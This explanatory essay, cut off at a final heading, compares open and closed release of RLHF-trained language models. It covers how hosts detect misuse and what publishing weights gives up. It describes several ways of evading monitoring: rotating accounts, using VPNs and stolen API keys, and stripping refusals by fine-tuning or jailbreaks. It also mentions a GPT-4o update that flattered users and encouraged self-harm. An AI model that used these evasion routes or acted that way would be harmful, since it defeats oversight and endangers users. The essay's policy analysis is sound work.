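# Open or closed release of RLHF-trained language models: monitoring misuse and sharing access

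## What is the choice between open and closed release?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text. It stores what it has learned in its weights, a list of billions of numbers (more than a trillion in the largest models) that training adjusts bit by bit. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and change it by training it further.

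A developer that has finished a model has to decide who gets the weights. If it posts them for anyone to download, the model is open-weight. If it keeps them on its own computers, or on those of a few chosen hosts, the model is closed, and other people use it through an app or an API (an interface that lets their own software send requests to the host's machines). The developer of a closed model can look at what people ask for and cut off a customer who uses the model for fraud. It can also decide who may be a customer, for what purposes and on which terms. A developer gives up these powers when it publishes the weights.

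OpenAI faced the choice between open and closed release in 2019 with GPT-2, which it released in stages. The choice became harder once developers learned to train models with human feedback.

### Training with human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. At that point it can continue a passage, but it doesn't reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns it into an assistant by training it to produce answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into InstructGPT.

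In the first of three steps, contractors wrote demonstrations of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts.

Next, the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time, and the researchers used the rankings to train a separate program, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r, which estimates how much people would like the answer. For every pair of answers in a ranking, training tries to make the following quantity small:

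−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(other answer) )

Here σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is large when the reward model scores the less preferred answer higher, and close to zero when it scores the preferred answer far above the other. After enough comparisons, the gap between two scores gives the log odds that a person would pick one answer over the other.

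Reinforcement learning comes last. The model that has learned from the demonstrations writes answers to a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. What the algorithm maximises is, in the main, the score minus a penalty:

r(answer) − β · log( probability of the answer now / probability before this step )

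The penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and β sets its strength. Without the penalty, the model could end up producing strange text that scores well, because the reward model only approximates human judgement. The final version of InstructGPT also trained on ordinary text prediction during this step to preserve older skills.

Ouyang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, less than 2 per cent of the 3,640 used for the original training of GPT-3. Yet the contractors preferred the large InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about 85 per cent of the time. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

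InstructGPT was not trained to refuse harmful requests. The contractors who produced its training data put helpfulness to the user first, and Ouyang and colleagues left refusals to later work, partly because whether an answer is harmful depends on how it is used. For example, someone may want toxic text to train a filter that catches it. They noted that the same techniques could teach a model to refuse if contractors demonstrated refusals and ranked polite refusals above harmful answers. Developers later did this, and refusal training is now a usual part of post-training, the stage after a model has learned to predict text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with more than 100 expert contributors, note that both open-weight and closed models can have such safeguards.

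### The dilemma in the InstructGPT paper

In the broader impacts section of their paper, Ouyang and colleagues list areas in which they think people should use language models only with great care or not at all, including medical diagnosis, political advertising, law enforcement, and decisions on credit, jobs and housing. They then go through the ways a developer could release such models.

If the developer open-sources the model, they write, it becomes hard to limit harmful applications in these areas "without proper regulation". If only the few organisations that can afford to train such models have access, most people cannot use the most advanced technology. As a middle course, one organisation can run the model on its own machines and offer it through an API. It can then restrict the model to certain applications, monitor for misuse, revoke the access of people who misuse it, and limit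 the rate of requests to prevent anyone from generating disinformation in bulk. But outsiders see less of how the system works, and the provider gains power because it has to decide where to set each of these limits.

The passage is short and not based on an experiment. Its writers worked for a company that had been selling API access, the middle option, since 2020, so it's no surprise that they list the most advantages for it. They do acknowledge the drawback that a private company makes the rules, which critics of closed models still complain about. The condition about regulation also matters, because Ouyang and colleagues claim only that open release takes away the developer's own means of controlling harm and that somebody else would have to supply one, not that harm becomes impossible to control.

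RLHF makes this dilemma harder than it was for plain text predictors, because a model that does what its user wants also does so for malicious users. Ouyang and colleagues say that following intentions better makes a model easier to misuse, and they give an example chosen to show this. When they asked GPT-3 how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it replied with a list of similar questions, such as how to get out of paying for a car, which would not help a thief. InstructGPT answered with several suggestions.

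Their measurements of toxic language show the same pattern. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 per cent less toxic output than GPT-3, but without that instruction the advantage disappeared. When the researchers told the models to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic than GPT-3 models of the same size, even when the prompts themselves were fairly harmless. Training had made the model more obedient, and whether that made it safer depended on who was instructing it.

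If people can prefer the output of a model with 1.3 billion weights to that of one with 175 billion, then a useful assistant no longer needs a data centre, and a published one can run on far more machines that nobody supervises. Honest users gain just as much, because a clinic or a student with one ordinary computer gets a working assistant instead of a text predictor that takes skill to steer.

Refusal training can ease the problem by teaching the model to decline harmful requests, but this behavior is stored in the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can change them. Bengio and colleagues conclude that such safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones.

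### Levels of access

"Open" and "closed" are shorthand. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, looked at five years of releases and sorted them along a scale from models that nobody outside the developer can touch to models with every component on public display. Toward the open end, outside researchers can audit and study a system more easily, and the developer finds it harder to control the risks. Bengio and colleagues use a similar scale with slightly different steps. Put together, the two look roughly like this:

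| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Nothing; they may not know that the model exists | Everything | Google's Flamingo |
| App | Type requests and read answers | Log and filter requests, ban users, withdraw the model | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Build the model into their own software | The same, and also approve uses and cap the number of requests | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
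| Hosted fine-tuning | Train the model further on their own examples without receiving the weights | The same, and also check the examples | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Gated download | Run and change their own copy after the developer approves them | Choose who gets a copy | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Open weights | Run and change their own copy without approval | Set licence terms | Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
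| Fully open | All of this, and also study or repeat the training | Publish new versions | EleutherAI's GPT-J |

Because there are so many steps, some writers object to treating release as a choice between two options. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls this a false dichotomy and argues that benefits and risks depend on exactly which components a developer makes public. The argument holds for what users can do, which grows fairly steadily from the top of the table to the bottom, but it holds less well for what the developer can do.

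Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, accepts that access is a spectrum but identifies one break in it, at the point where the weights become public. Until then, the developer can update its filters, monitor use, revoke access or shut the model down. Afterwards it can do none of these, because people run copies that the developer cannot see. A developer can move from an API to open weights at any time, but it cannot go back. For anyone worried about misuse, the choice is therefore between two options, open and closed, each with several versions.

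Gated download falls between open and closed release. The developer chooses the recipients, as it does with an API, but cannot reliably find out what they do with their copies or whom they pass them on to. Solaiman considers gating unreliable as a technical mechanism because researchers in the same circles share things with one another, though she thinks it still creates a barrier. Plans to delay the release of weights can also fail. In 2022, Stability AI opened its image generator, Stable Diffusion, to users on a hosted service before releasing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

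### Open-weight and open-source

Many people, including Ouyang and colleagues, use "open-source" to mean that a model's weights are public. The term has a stricter sense in software, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written the Open Source AI Definition for AI systems. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it, and share it with or without changes. The developer must therefore provide, under suitable terms, the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

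The developer has to describe all the data, including how it selected them and how people labelled them, but need not release all of them, since it may have no right to share some. For a model trained with RLHF, the description would include how contractors produced the demonstrations and rankings. Someone who downloads only the weights can see how the model behaves and alter it, but gets none of this information, including what the raters were told to prefer.

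Most well-known "open-source" models fail this test. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Meta's Llama models, which are open-weight models. They come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence restricts what people may do with them.

The difference matters a lot in research and business. An auditor who wants to trace the source of a bias needs the data and the code, and a company that builds on a model needs to know that the licence permits it. The difference matters much less for misuse, because a fraudster needs only the weights and is unlikely to be put off by licence terms. Once the weights are public, withholding the training data does not help the developer keep control of the model.

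### From GPT-3 to late 2026

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 through an API instead of open-sourcing it. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons. The first was that selling access would pay for its research. The second was that few organizations other than large companies could afford to run models of this size. The third was that an API made it easier to respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source release "access cannot be adjusted" if harmful applications turn up. Customers had to apply to a private beta, and OpenAI reviewed each product before it could go live, with questions including who the end users would be and how open-ended the use was.

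Hosting a model also lets the developer see what users want from it, an advantage the announcement mentioned only briefly. All the prompts in the reinforcement learning step of InstructGPT came from users of OpenAI's API, and the company had notified them that it might train on their data. A developer that publishes weights and leaves the hosting to others does not get this data.

In Solaiman's survey, which runs to 2022, language models with fewer than six billion weights tended to be open, while more powerful ones, especially from big firms, tended to be closed. In July 2023, however, Meta offered the weights of Llama 2 for download under its own licence. These included chat versions already trained with RLHF, so people could download a finished assistant and not just a text predictor.

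Llama 2 was well short of the best closed models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek came much closer with R1, an open-weight model that Bengio and colleagues say performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. OpenAI had by then softened its position. In a comment to a US government agency, OpenAI (2024) described open weights and APIs as tools that were both worth having, and pointed to smaller models whose weights it had published, such as the speech recogniser Whisper. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2.

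By 2026 Chinese developers were leading in open weights, and their motives were partly commercial. Moonshot AI presented its model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026, and three days later it had to stop taking new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organisations run the model on their own machines, extending its use far beyond what Moonshot could host.

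The strongest models are still closed. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first as of 3 December 2026. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had been out for two days.

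## What misuse can a company detect when it hosts the model?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have teams that look for misuse of the models they host, and all publish accounts of what they find.

### From sign-up to ban

Before a user types anything, the company can ask for an email address, a phone number and a means of payment, block whole countries, and vet customers individually before granting them riskier abilities. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes Russian propagandists who got in through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes Iranian officials who also used VPNs to reach Claude, and verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. Stricter identity checks would make accounts harder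 to fake, though perhaps not much harder, since a criminal group that Anthropic investigated had already automated sign-ups at exchanges and online marketplaces, including identity verification.

Sign-up details are still worth collecting because investigators can match them against other evidence later. OpenAI (2025) describes a group of accounts that showed signs of working for Chinese intelligence. At least one had a sign-up email address that, according to public reports, was also used to send phishing messages.

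The company logs requests and answers along with the account, time and network address. It needs this log because a lot of misuse becomes recognisable only in hindsight. Some users also identify themselves in what they type. The Iranian officials who had tried hard to hide their location told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what their role was.

Nobody can read every conversation, so the company runs classifiers. A classifier is a program, often a small language model, that scores how likely a text is to involve, for example, fraud or malware. It can check the request, the answer or both. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the company can block the answer immediately, or let it through and queue the conversation for review. Google lists classifiers among its controls for Gemini, along with protections inside the model and disabling malicious accounts.

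Refusal training is one protection inside the model, but users often respond to a refusal by negotiating. Claude refused to help with parts of an election-manipulation platform that an Istanbul technology company was building, and identified one document as material for political defamation. The user negotiated for milder wording and kept building.

A bigger difficulty for classifiers is that much misuse looks like office work. A Russian operative at a radio station in the Central African Republic had Claude write job descriptions, employment contracts and a scoring system for staff. The Russian operation that OpenAI shut down used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A classifier that flagged such requests would also flag thousands of honest managers.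 OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company's investigators therefore look at patterns of behaviour as well as single exchanges.

Investigators can find patterns of misuse by linking accounts. One person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, but used a script that sent the same request each time, for 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic traced about 70 seemingly independent news websites to one account and a French advertising agency because the sites shared hosting behind a single deployment. Other groups reused the same instruction files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions.

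Human investigators then work out what the accounts are for and who is behind them. They combine the logs with public records, journalists' findings and data from social media companies, because the host can't see what happens to text after the user copies it.

The company can respond by blocking an answer, limiting the rate of requests, or banning the account or the whole organisation. Anthropic says it also contacted victims and authorities after a series of data thefts, and it regularly shares technical traces, such as web domains and network addresses, so that other companies can search their own systems. The company also uses what investigators learn to update its classifiers. If the problem is in the model itself, the company can change or withdraw it for everyone at once, which it could not do after publishing the weights. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI rolled back an update to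 GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users.

### Why most alarms are false

Serious misuse is rare compared with ordinary use, which makes it hard to find even with an excellent classifier. Here is an invented example. Of 10 million conversations, 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the harmful ones and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the rest:

0.99 × 100 = 99 correct flags

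0.001 × 9,999,900 ≈ 10,000 false alarms

Only about one flag in 100 is correct. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each flagged conversation, reviewing them all takes about 1,700 hours.

Suppose the company runs a second check on the flagged conversations, using the account's history instead of the text. This check is cruder, catching 90 per cent of harmful cases and wrongly flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. If its errors are independent of the classifier's, 89 of the 99 harmful conversations stay flagged, along with about 100 of the 10,000 harmless ones. Nearly half of the remaining flags are correct, and reviewers need about 30 hours to check them.

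Multiplying odds gives the same result. Before any flag, the odds that a conversation is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. A flag from the classifier multiplies them by 0.99/0.001 = 990, raising them to roughly 1 to 101. A further flag from the account check multiplies them by 0.9/0.01 = 90, raising them to roughly 90 to 101, a probability of 47 per cent.

The improvement depends on the two checks making different mistakes. Companies pay penetration testers to find weaknesses by breaking into their systems, and a tester's questions and account history may both look like an attacker's. If half of the classifier's false alarms come from people like this, and the account check flags all of them again, about 5,050 false alarms remain.

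| Checks | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | 99 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| Classifier and an independent account check | 89 | about 100 | 47% |
| The same, but both checks mistake penetration testers for attackers | 89 | about 5,050 | 2% |

Linking accounts helps for a similar reason. Suppose each account in the example has 20 conversations, which makes 500,000 accounts. Suppose also that all 100 harmful conversations come from five of them. A rule that selects accounts with three or more flags would find all five almost every time. It would also select fewer than one innocent account on average if false alarms fall at random, though they don't quite, since the penetration tester asks alarming questions every day. But if the attackers spread their 100 conversations over 100 accounts, the rule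 finds practically none of them, which gives someone a good reason to rotate through 29 accounts.

### What the companies have caught

The best-known case is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations and had it do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and banned the accounts as it identified them, but the group had already broken into a small number of its targets.

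Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the report, attackers of every kind, from state services to individuals, had by then adopted that campaign's method. The table lists eleven of the report's cases.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | How far it had gone |
|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage, mainly against Ukraine and other European countries | Not stated | Email taken from at least eight organisations, and over 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
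| Data theft and extortion by suspected members of the ShinyHunters group | Not stated | Over a terabyte taken from one technology provider; data of about 200 organisations taken through one software supplier |
| Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group that included two students | Not stated | About 50 targets; pupils' and citizens' records taken |
| Attacks on AI companies by a Russian-speaking criminal | Not stated | About 30 companies attacked in four days; no access to the unreleased Claude model that the attacker wanted |
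| A lone activist's attacks on European parties and media | Not stated | Inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Pro-Russian radio in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Daily FM broadcasts |
| Fake news sites run by a French agency | Continuing investigations in the region | At least 8,913 articles, few real readers |
| Election platform aimed at Malaysia | Internal detection | About 1,000 fake accounts, no sign of a real audience |
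| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Internal detection | Published, and in at least one case broadcast |
| Propaganda by three Iranian state bodies | Internal investigation | Spread by channels close to the Revolutionary Guards |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Internal investigation | At least 300 invented stories, with matching videos on several platforms |

Most of the hackers had reached real victims before Anthropic stopped them, partly because the attacks moved quickly. A ShinyHunters affiliate used a single stolen access token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a case in which attackers with one compromised cloud account used an AI coding chatbot to steal passwords and keys en masse in under six hours. A reviewer who opens the flagged conversation the next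 morning is too late to help that victim. Only an automatic block is fast enough, but in the example above it would also cut off 10,000 harmless conversations. A late ban can still protect later victims, since many of these campaigns lasted for weeks.

Companies have more time to catch influence operations, which are covert attempts to sway public opinion. A social media company usually notices one when the posts are already circulating, whereas Anthropic can see people choosing targets and writing the material. Anthropic says it stopped several operations before they built an audience. It is unclear how much the bans helped, because most such operations never find an audience anyway. The operations with the widest reach in Anthropic's report worked through state media, which already had an audience.

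Some leads came from outside the host's logs. In the Central African case, outside researchers provided the first one. On 11 September 2025, sites in the French agency's network published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another, which anyone on the web could have noticed. Investigators would still have such clues if the propagandists had used an open-weight model, but tracing the network to its owner would be harder.

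OpenAI's latest cases went further than most of these. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, names them Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines. The Russians behind Dark Clark ran a sham research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. The Russians used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Fact-checkers and officials had to rebut some of the false claims because so many people had seen them. Bot Mutiny notes that OpenAI placed the operation in Category 5 of a six-step scale of reach, higher than any it had disrupted before. The Iranians behind Bogus Bylines pitched articles to editors under the names of seven invented journalists, and nearly 100 articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Antoniuk doesn't explain how OpenAI found either group.

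OpenAI also acts against ordinary crime. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that in August 2026 the company banned accounts and blocked new registrations over romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls run from Poipet, Cambodia. The scammers were already using ChatGPT for these frauds when OpenAI acted.

Google has a wider view because it also investigates break-ins for other companies, so it can find attacks in which nobody used a Google model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on casework from Google's subsidiary Mandiant, the group's own research and the use of Gemini. Google discovered that one group of hackers had an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw and was planning a mass attack. It believes the hackers developed the exploit with AI, and says its discovery "may have prevented"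 the attack. In November 2026, Google reported what it calls the first fully automated AI cyberattack, run by Russian-speaking hackers with a system that Google named exploit_agent. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that such tools succeed on their own but leave noisy traces.

### What the companies cannot count

None of this gives a rate of misuse. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which "aren't typical misuse". To work out a rate, an outsider would need to know how many conversations the company checked, how many it flagged, how many flags were correct and how much misuse it missed.

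The company can hardly know how much misuse it missed. In the invented example, the classifier misses one harmful conversation, which is left among nearly 10 million unflagged ones. If staff read 100,000 of these at random, they would have a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Companies can test a classifier on misuse they know about or on attacks their own staff invent, but they learn little from this about methods that nobody there has thought of.

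When a company finds no misuse, it's hard to know why. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, and points to their extra safeguards. The safeguards may well have worked, but attackers may also have found cheaper models good enough, or used the stronger ones without anyone noticing.

Some of the figures come from the people misusing the model. The Malaysian platform's dashboard showed millions of views for a senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify them. In the Dark Clark case, some of the material OpenAI read was reports that propagandists wrote to their superiors, which they had reason to exaggerate.

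After a ban, the company can see whether a user comes back, but usually not whether the user goes elsewhere. OpenAI exposed a Russian influence operation in October 2024 and had to ban it again a year later. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that by then the people behind it were also trying to make videos with other companies' AI tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) adds that attackers may use different models at different stages of their work, so each host sees only part of it. If attackers run one stage on their own computer with an open-weight model, no host sees that stage.

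### Does fear of exposure keep attackers away?

Logs might deter some misuse even when the company reads them too late to stop it. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that attackers could always set up fake accounts and coax a hosted model into helping them, but they risked the company finding them out afterwards and exposing their methods, goals and targets to defenders. He says this risk seems to have limited attackers' use of AI agents.

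He thinks GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, removed that risk. He says many people rate it as equal or nearly equal to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at the kind of programming that makes up most hacking. He expects that training it to accept any request would be trivial. It runs on eight H200s (Nvidia data-centre chips), which an attacker could keep in a warehouse.

Saxe is right that attackers who run the model themselves leave no record with its developer. OpenAI and Microsoft disrupted several state hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and OpenAI told the US government in 2024 that this would have been impossible if the groups could have run those models on their own hardware.

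But Saxe gives no data on whether fear of exposure deters attackers, and the disclosed cases suggest that it fails to deter many serious ones. The Russian spies in Anthropic's report, whom Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, had a great deal to hide, yet they used Claude to scout targets, run phishing campaigns, rebuild malware that security products had detected, and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Anthropic then published the names of their malware and described their methods. If they feared this kind of exposure, they either accepted the risk or thought they would avoid it.

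Criminals do care about being identified. The activist who attacked European parties worked for a month entirely on API keys (the codes that let software use a customer's account) that other people had left exposed, which mixed the attack traffic with the owners' own. Mitchell reports that average black-market prices for access to Gemini, Claude and coding tools more than doubled in 2026, so demand for hosted models rose even though the hosts monitor use. Some buyers surely want expensive computing at someone else's cost, but a stolen key also hides who the attacker is. The host can still see the attacker's methods and targets, which Saxe thinks attackers most want to keep secret.

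This evidence is biased in the other direction, because monitoring reports don't include attackers whom monitoring scared off. A fair test would compare which models attackers chose before and after GLM-5.2 came out. Running a model of that size privately also takes expensive equipment, unless the attacker rents the equipment from a host, which may keep logs. Some attackers may avoid the cost by using stolen computing power. Mitchell describes an intruder who got into a victim's cloud account, started machines there and requested more graphics processors to run AI.

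Monitoring probably deters some attackers who fear exposure, but the stronger argument for it is that it interrupts and exposes those who use the hosted model anyway. When attackers switch to open weights, investigators have to rely on what they find on the victims' machines. The noisy traces that Otto mentions help, but they turn up after the attack has begun, whereas a host's logs can show the plans beforehand.

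### What monitoring costs everyone else

To find misuse, a company has to keep what people write to a chatbot and sometimes have staff read it. In the invented example, reviewers who rely on the classifier alone open about 10,000 innocent conversations to find 99 harmful ones. Some of the innocent ones will be about illnesses, marriages or trouble at work. Anthropic's report gives an idea of how much a host can learn about a person. Anthropic knew what the two students in the Chinese-speaking group were studying, and that one of them had interned at one security company and was interviewing at another. The students were attacking other people's systems, but a host could put together the same kind of profile of any regular user.

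People other than the host's reviewers can also gain access to stored conversations. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by *The New York Times*.

A company can protect privacy by storing less data, but it then detects less misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered not to keep some business customers' requests and answers. A classifier can still check this traffic as it passes, but investigators can't review it later or link it to earlier attacks. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to ask that their data not be kept, but a spy could pose as one of them and ask for the same terms.

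If the company in the example banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would wrongly ban up to 10,000 innocent users. A business that had built its product on the API could see that product stop working overnight. Penetration testers run a higher risk of a wrongful ban than most users, although their work makes other people safer. Victims of key theft do too, because the attacker's activity appears under their name. The company may not be able to tell from the log alone whether the customer or a thief was responsible.

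Finally, the company decides for itself what counts as misuse. Anthropic's report lists distillation, the training of another model on Claude's answers, alongside biological misuse and weapons development. Distillation can have security consequences, but it also helps Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial reason to count it as misuse.

Decisions about political speech are more delicate. Anthropic acted against both supporters of governments and opposition movements, so it did not simply side with those in power. But its nine influence cases came from Russia, Iran, Turkey, the Gulf, South Asia, Africa and Europe, and none from the United States. Americans may have run no such operations on Claude, or Anthropic may not have looked for them as hard. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably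 Chinese, that the company banned. OpenAI has a large commercial stake in how those debates turn out. It may have been right about every account, but outsiders can check only the public posts, because OpenAI holds the logs that would settle the matter.

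## Does safety training survive once the weights are public?

Sign-up checks, classifiers, logs and bans run on the host's computers, so people who download the weights don't get them. The download does include the model's refusal training and any gaps in its knowledge, such as subjects it never learned.

| Safeguard | Where it works | What happens on publication |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and bans | The developer's accounts | Disappears |
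| Logs and investigations | The developer's servers | Disappears, unless a company that hosts a copy keeps its own |
| Filters on requests and answers | Software around the model | The developer can supply them, but users can leave them off |
| Repair and recall | The developer's servers | The developer can offer a new version, but old copies remain |
| Refusal training | The weights | Comes with every copy, but further training can reverse it |
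| Missing knowledge | The weights | Comes with every copy, and an attacker has to supply what is missing |

### What the developer loses

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones. More people can access open models, users can customise them more deeply, and users can run and adapt them on their own hardware. The developer can't withdraw access, and can't monitor or moderate use.

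Once the weights are public, developers can no longer vet users. A licence may exclude some people, but Kapoor and colleagues consider such limits hard to enforce. They cite Meta's first LLaMA model, which was available only to approved researchers in 2023 but soon spread far beyond them. Some practical barriers remain, since users still need expertise and computing power.

When people run a model on their own computers, the developer has no logs of what they do with it. This lets a hospital keep its patient records private, but it also hides evidence of fraud. Many people instead rent computers or use a platform that hosts open models. Such a platform knows which model a customer is running, so Kapoor and colleagues think developers might arrange some monitoring with it. A developer can also publish filters alongside the weights, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk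 Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes these as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases from 2025 to show what it means to lose the ability to recall a model. OpenAI could roll back the April update to GPT-4o, which outside evaluators had found flattered users and encouraged self-harm. In August, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people then downloaded more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If evaluators found a similar fault in gpt-oss, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but, as Bengio and colleagues note, could not make anyone switch. Hugging Face could remove the faulty version, which would stop many casual users but nobody who already had a copy.

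Malicious users played no part in the fault in GPT-4o, so the inability to recall public weights matters for accidents as well as misuse. But being unable to recall a model also helps researchers who want to repeat an experiment, because they need the same model to be available later and developers of closed models regularly retire theirs.

### Why further training undoes refusals

Users can customise an open model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples. Fine-tuning can teach the model legal drafting or a minority language, but it can also weaken the safeguards trained into the weights by teaching the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

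The RLHF formula, a reward score minus a penalty of strength β for drifting, helps to explain why refusals are fragile. If training maximises it exactly, the odds that the model answers a harmful request instead of refusing it change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(−gap/β)

The gap here is the reward model's score for a refusal minus its score for an answer. Suppose the model was originally nine times as likely to answer as to refuse, the gap is 2 and β is 0.2. Multiplying the odds of an answer by e^(−2/0.2), or about 1/22,000, lowers them from 9:1 to about 1:2,400.

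That change shifts only the balance between answering and refusing. Suppose also that a correct harmful answer was three times as likely as an incorrect one before training. If the reward model gives both the same low score, the correct answer is still three times as likely afterward. The model keeps what it learned about the subject but becomes very unlikely to produce it. Real training only approximates the formula, and developers also teach refusals in other ways, but experiments suggest the same. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning mostly added a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stayed in place, and a little further training revived them.

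Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI confirmed that further training could remove the model's safeguards. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that OpenAI trained to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its abilities on a general science test. Casper and colleagues report that people have already shared thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards, so most attackers wouldn't have to do this training themselves.

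People also undo safety training by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own legal documents may weaken the refusals even if the documents are harmless. The new examples don't train the model to keep refusing, and the changes that improve its legal drafting can disturb whatever produced the refusals. The company may not notice, since its staff have no reason to make harmful requests.

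Kapoor and colleagues point out that customers can also weaken the safety training of closed models through hosted fine-tuning. The host can inspect the training examples, though Casper and colleagues say that reliably detecting disguised harmful examples is still an open problem. But the altered model stays on the host's machines, where the host can monitor or delete it.

### GLM-5.2's safeguards

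The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested the safeguards of GLM-5.2, the Z.ai model that worries Saxe. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026) describes the results as mixed. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so the tests excluded any filters that Z.ai may use on its own service.

The testers wrote 30 hacking requests with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose, and GLM-5.2 refused most of them. It still refused most of them when the testers added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.

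In ten further tasks, the testers gave GLM-5.2 a known flaw in a browser component and asked it to build a working attack. It did not refuse any of them.

The model's safety training evidently responds to a stated bad purpose, which an attacker can leave out. Refusing all tasks that attackers might request, whatever the stated purpose, would also shut out penetration testers, and a private copy has no account history that could help tell them from attackers.

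In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models tested, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct. The American models were tested with their developers' filters running outside the model, so the gap does not prove that Z.ai trained its model less carefully. The gap does reflect what users get in practice, because a closed model comes with its filters, while a self-hosted one need not have any.

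CAISI calls these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because it tried only prompts and did not alter the weights. It adds that anyone who hosts the model can get around the safeguards, even if the safeguards resist prompts well. This supports Saxe's expectation that removing GLM-5.2's refusals would be easy, although CAISI did not try to remove them. The refusals are still useful against people who use the model unmodified, and Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or the incentive to modify it.

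### Removing knowledge after training

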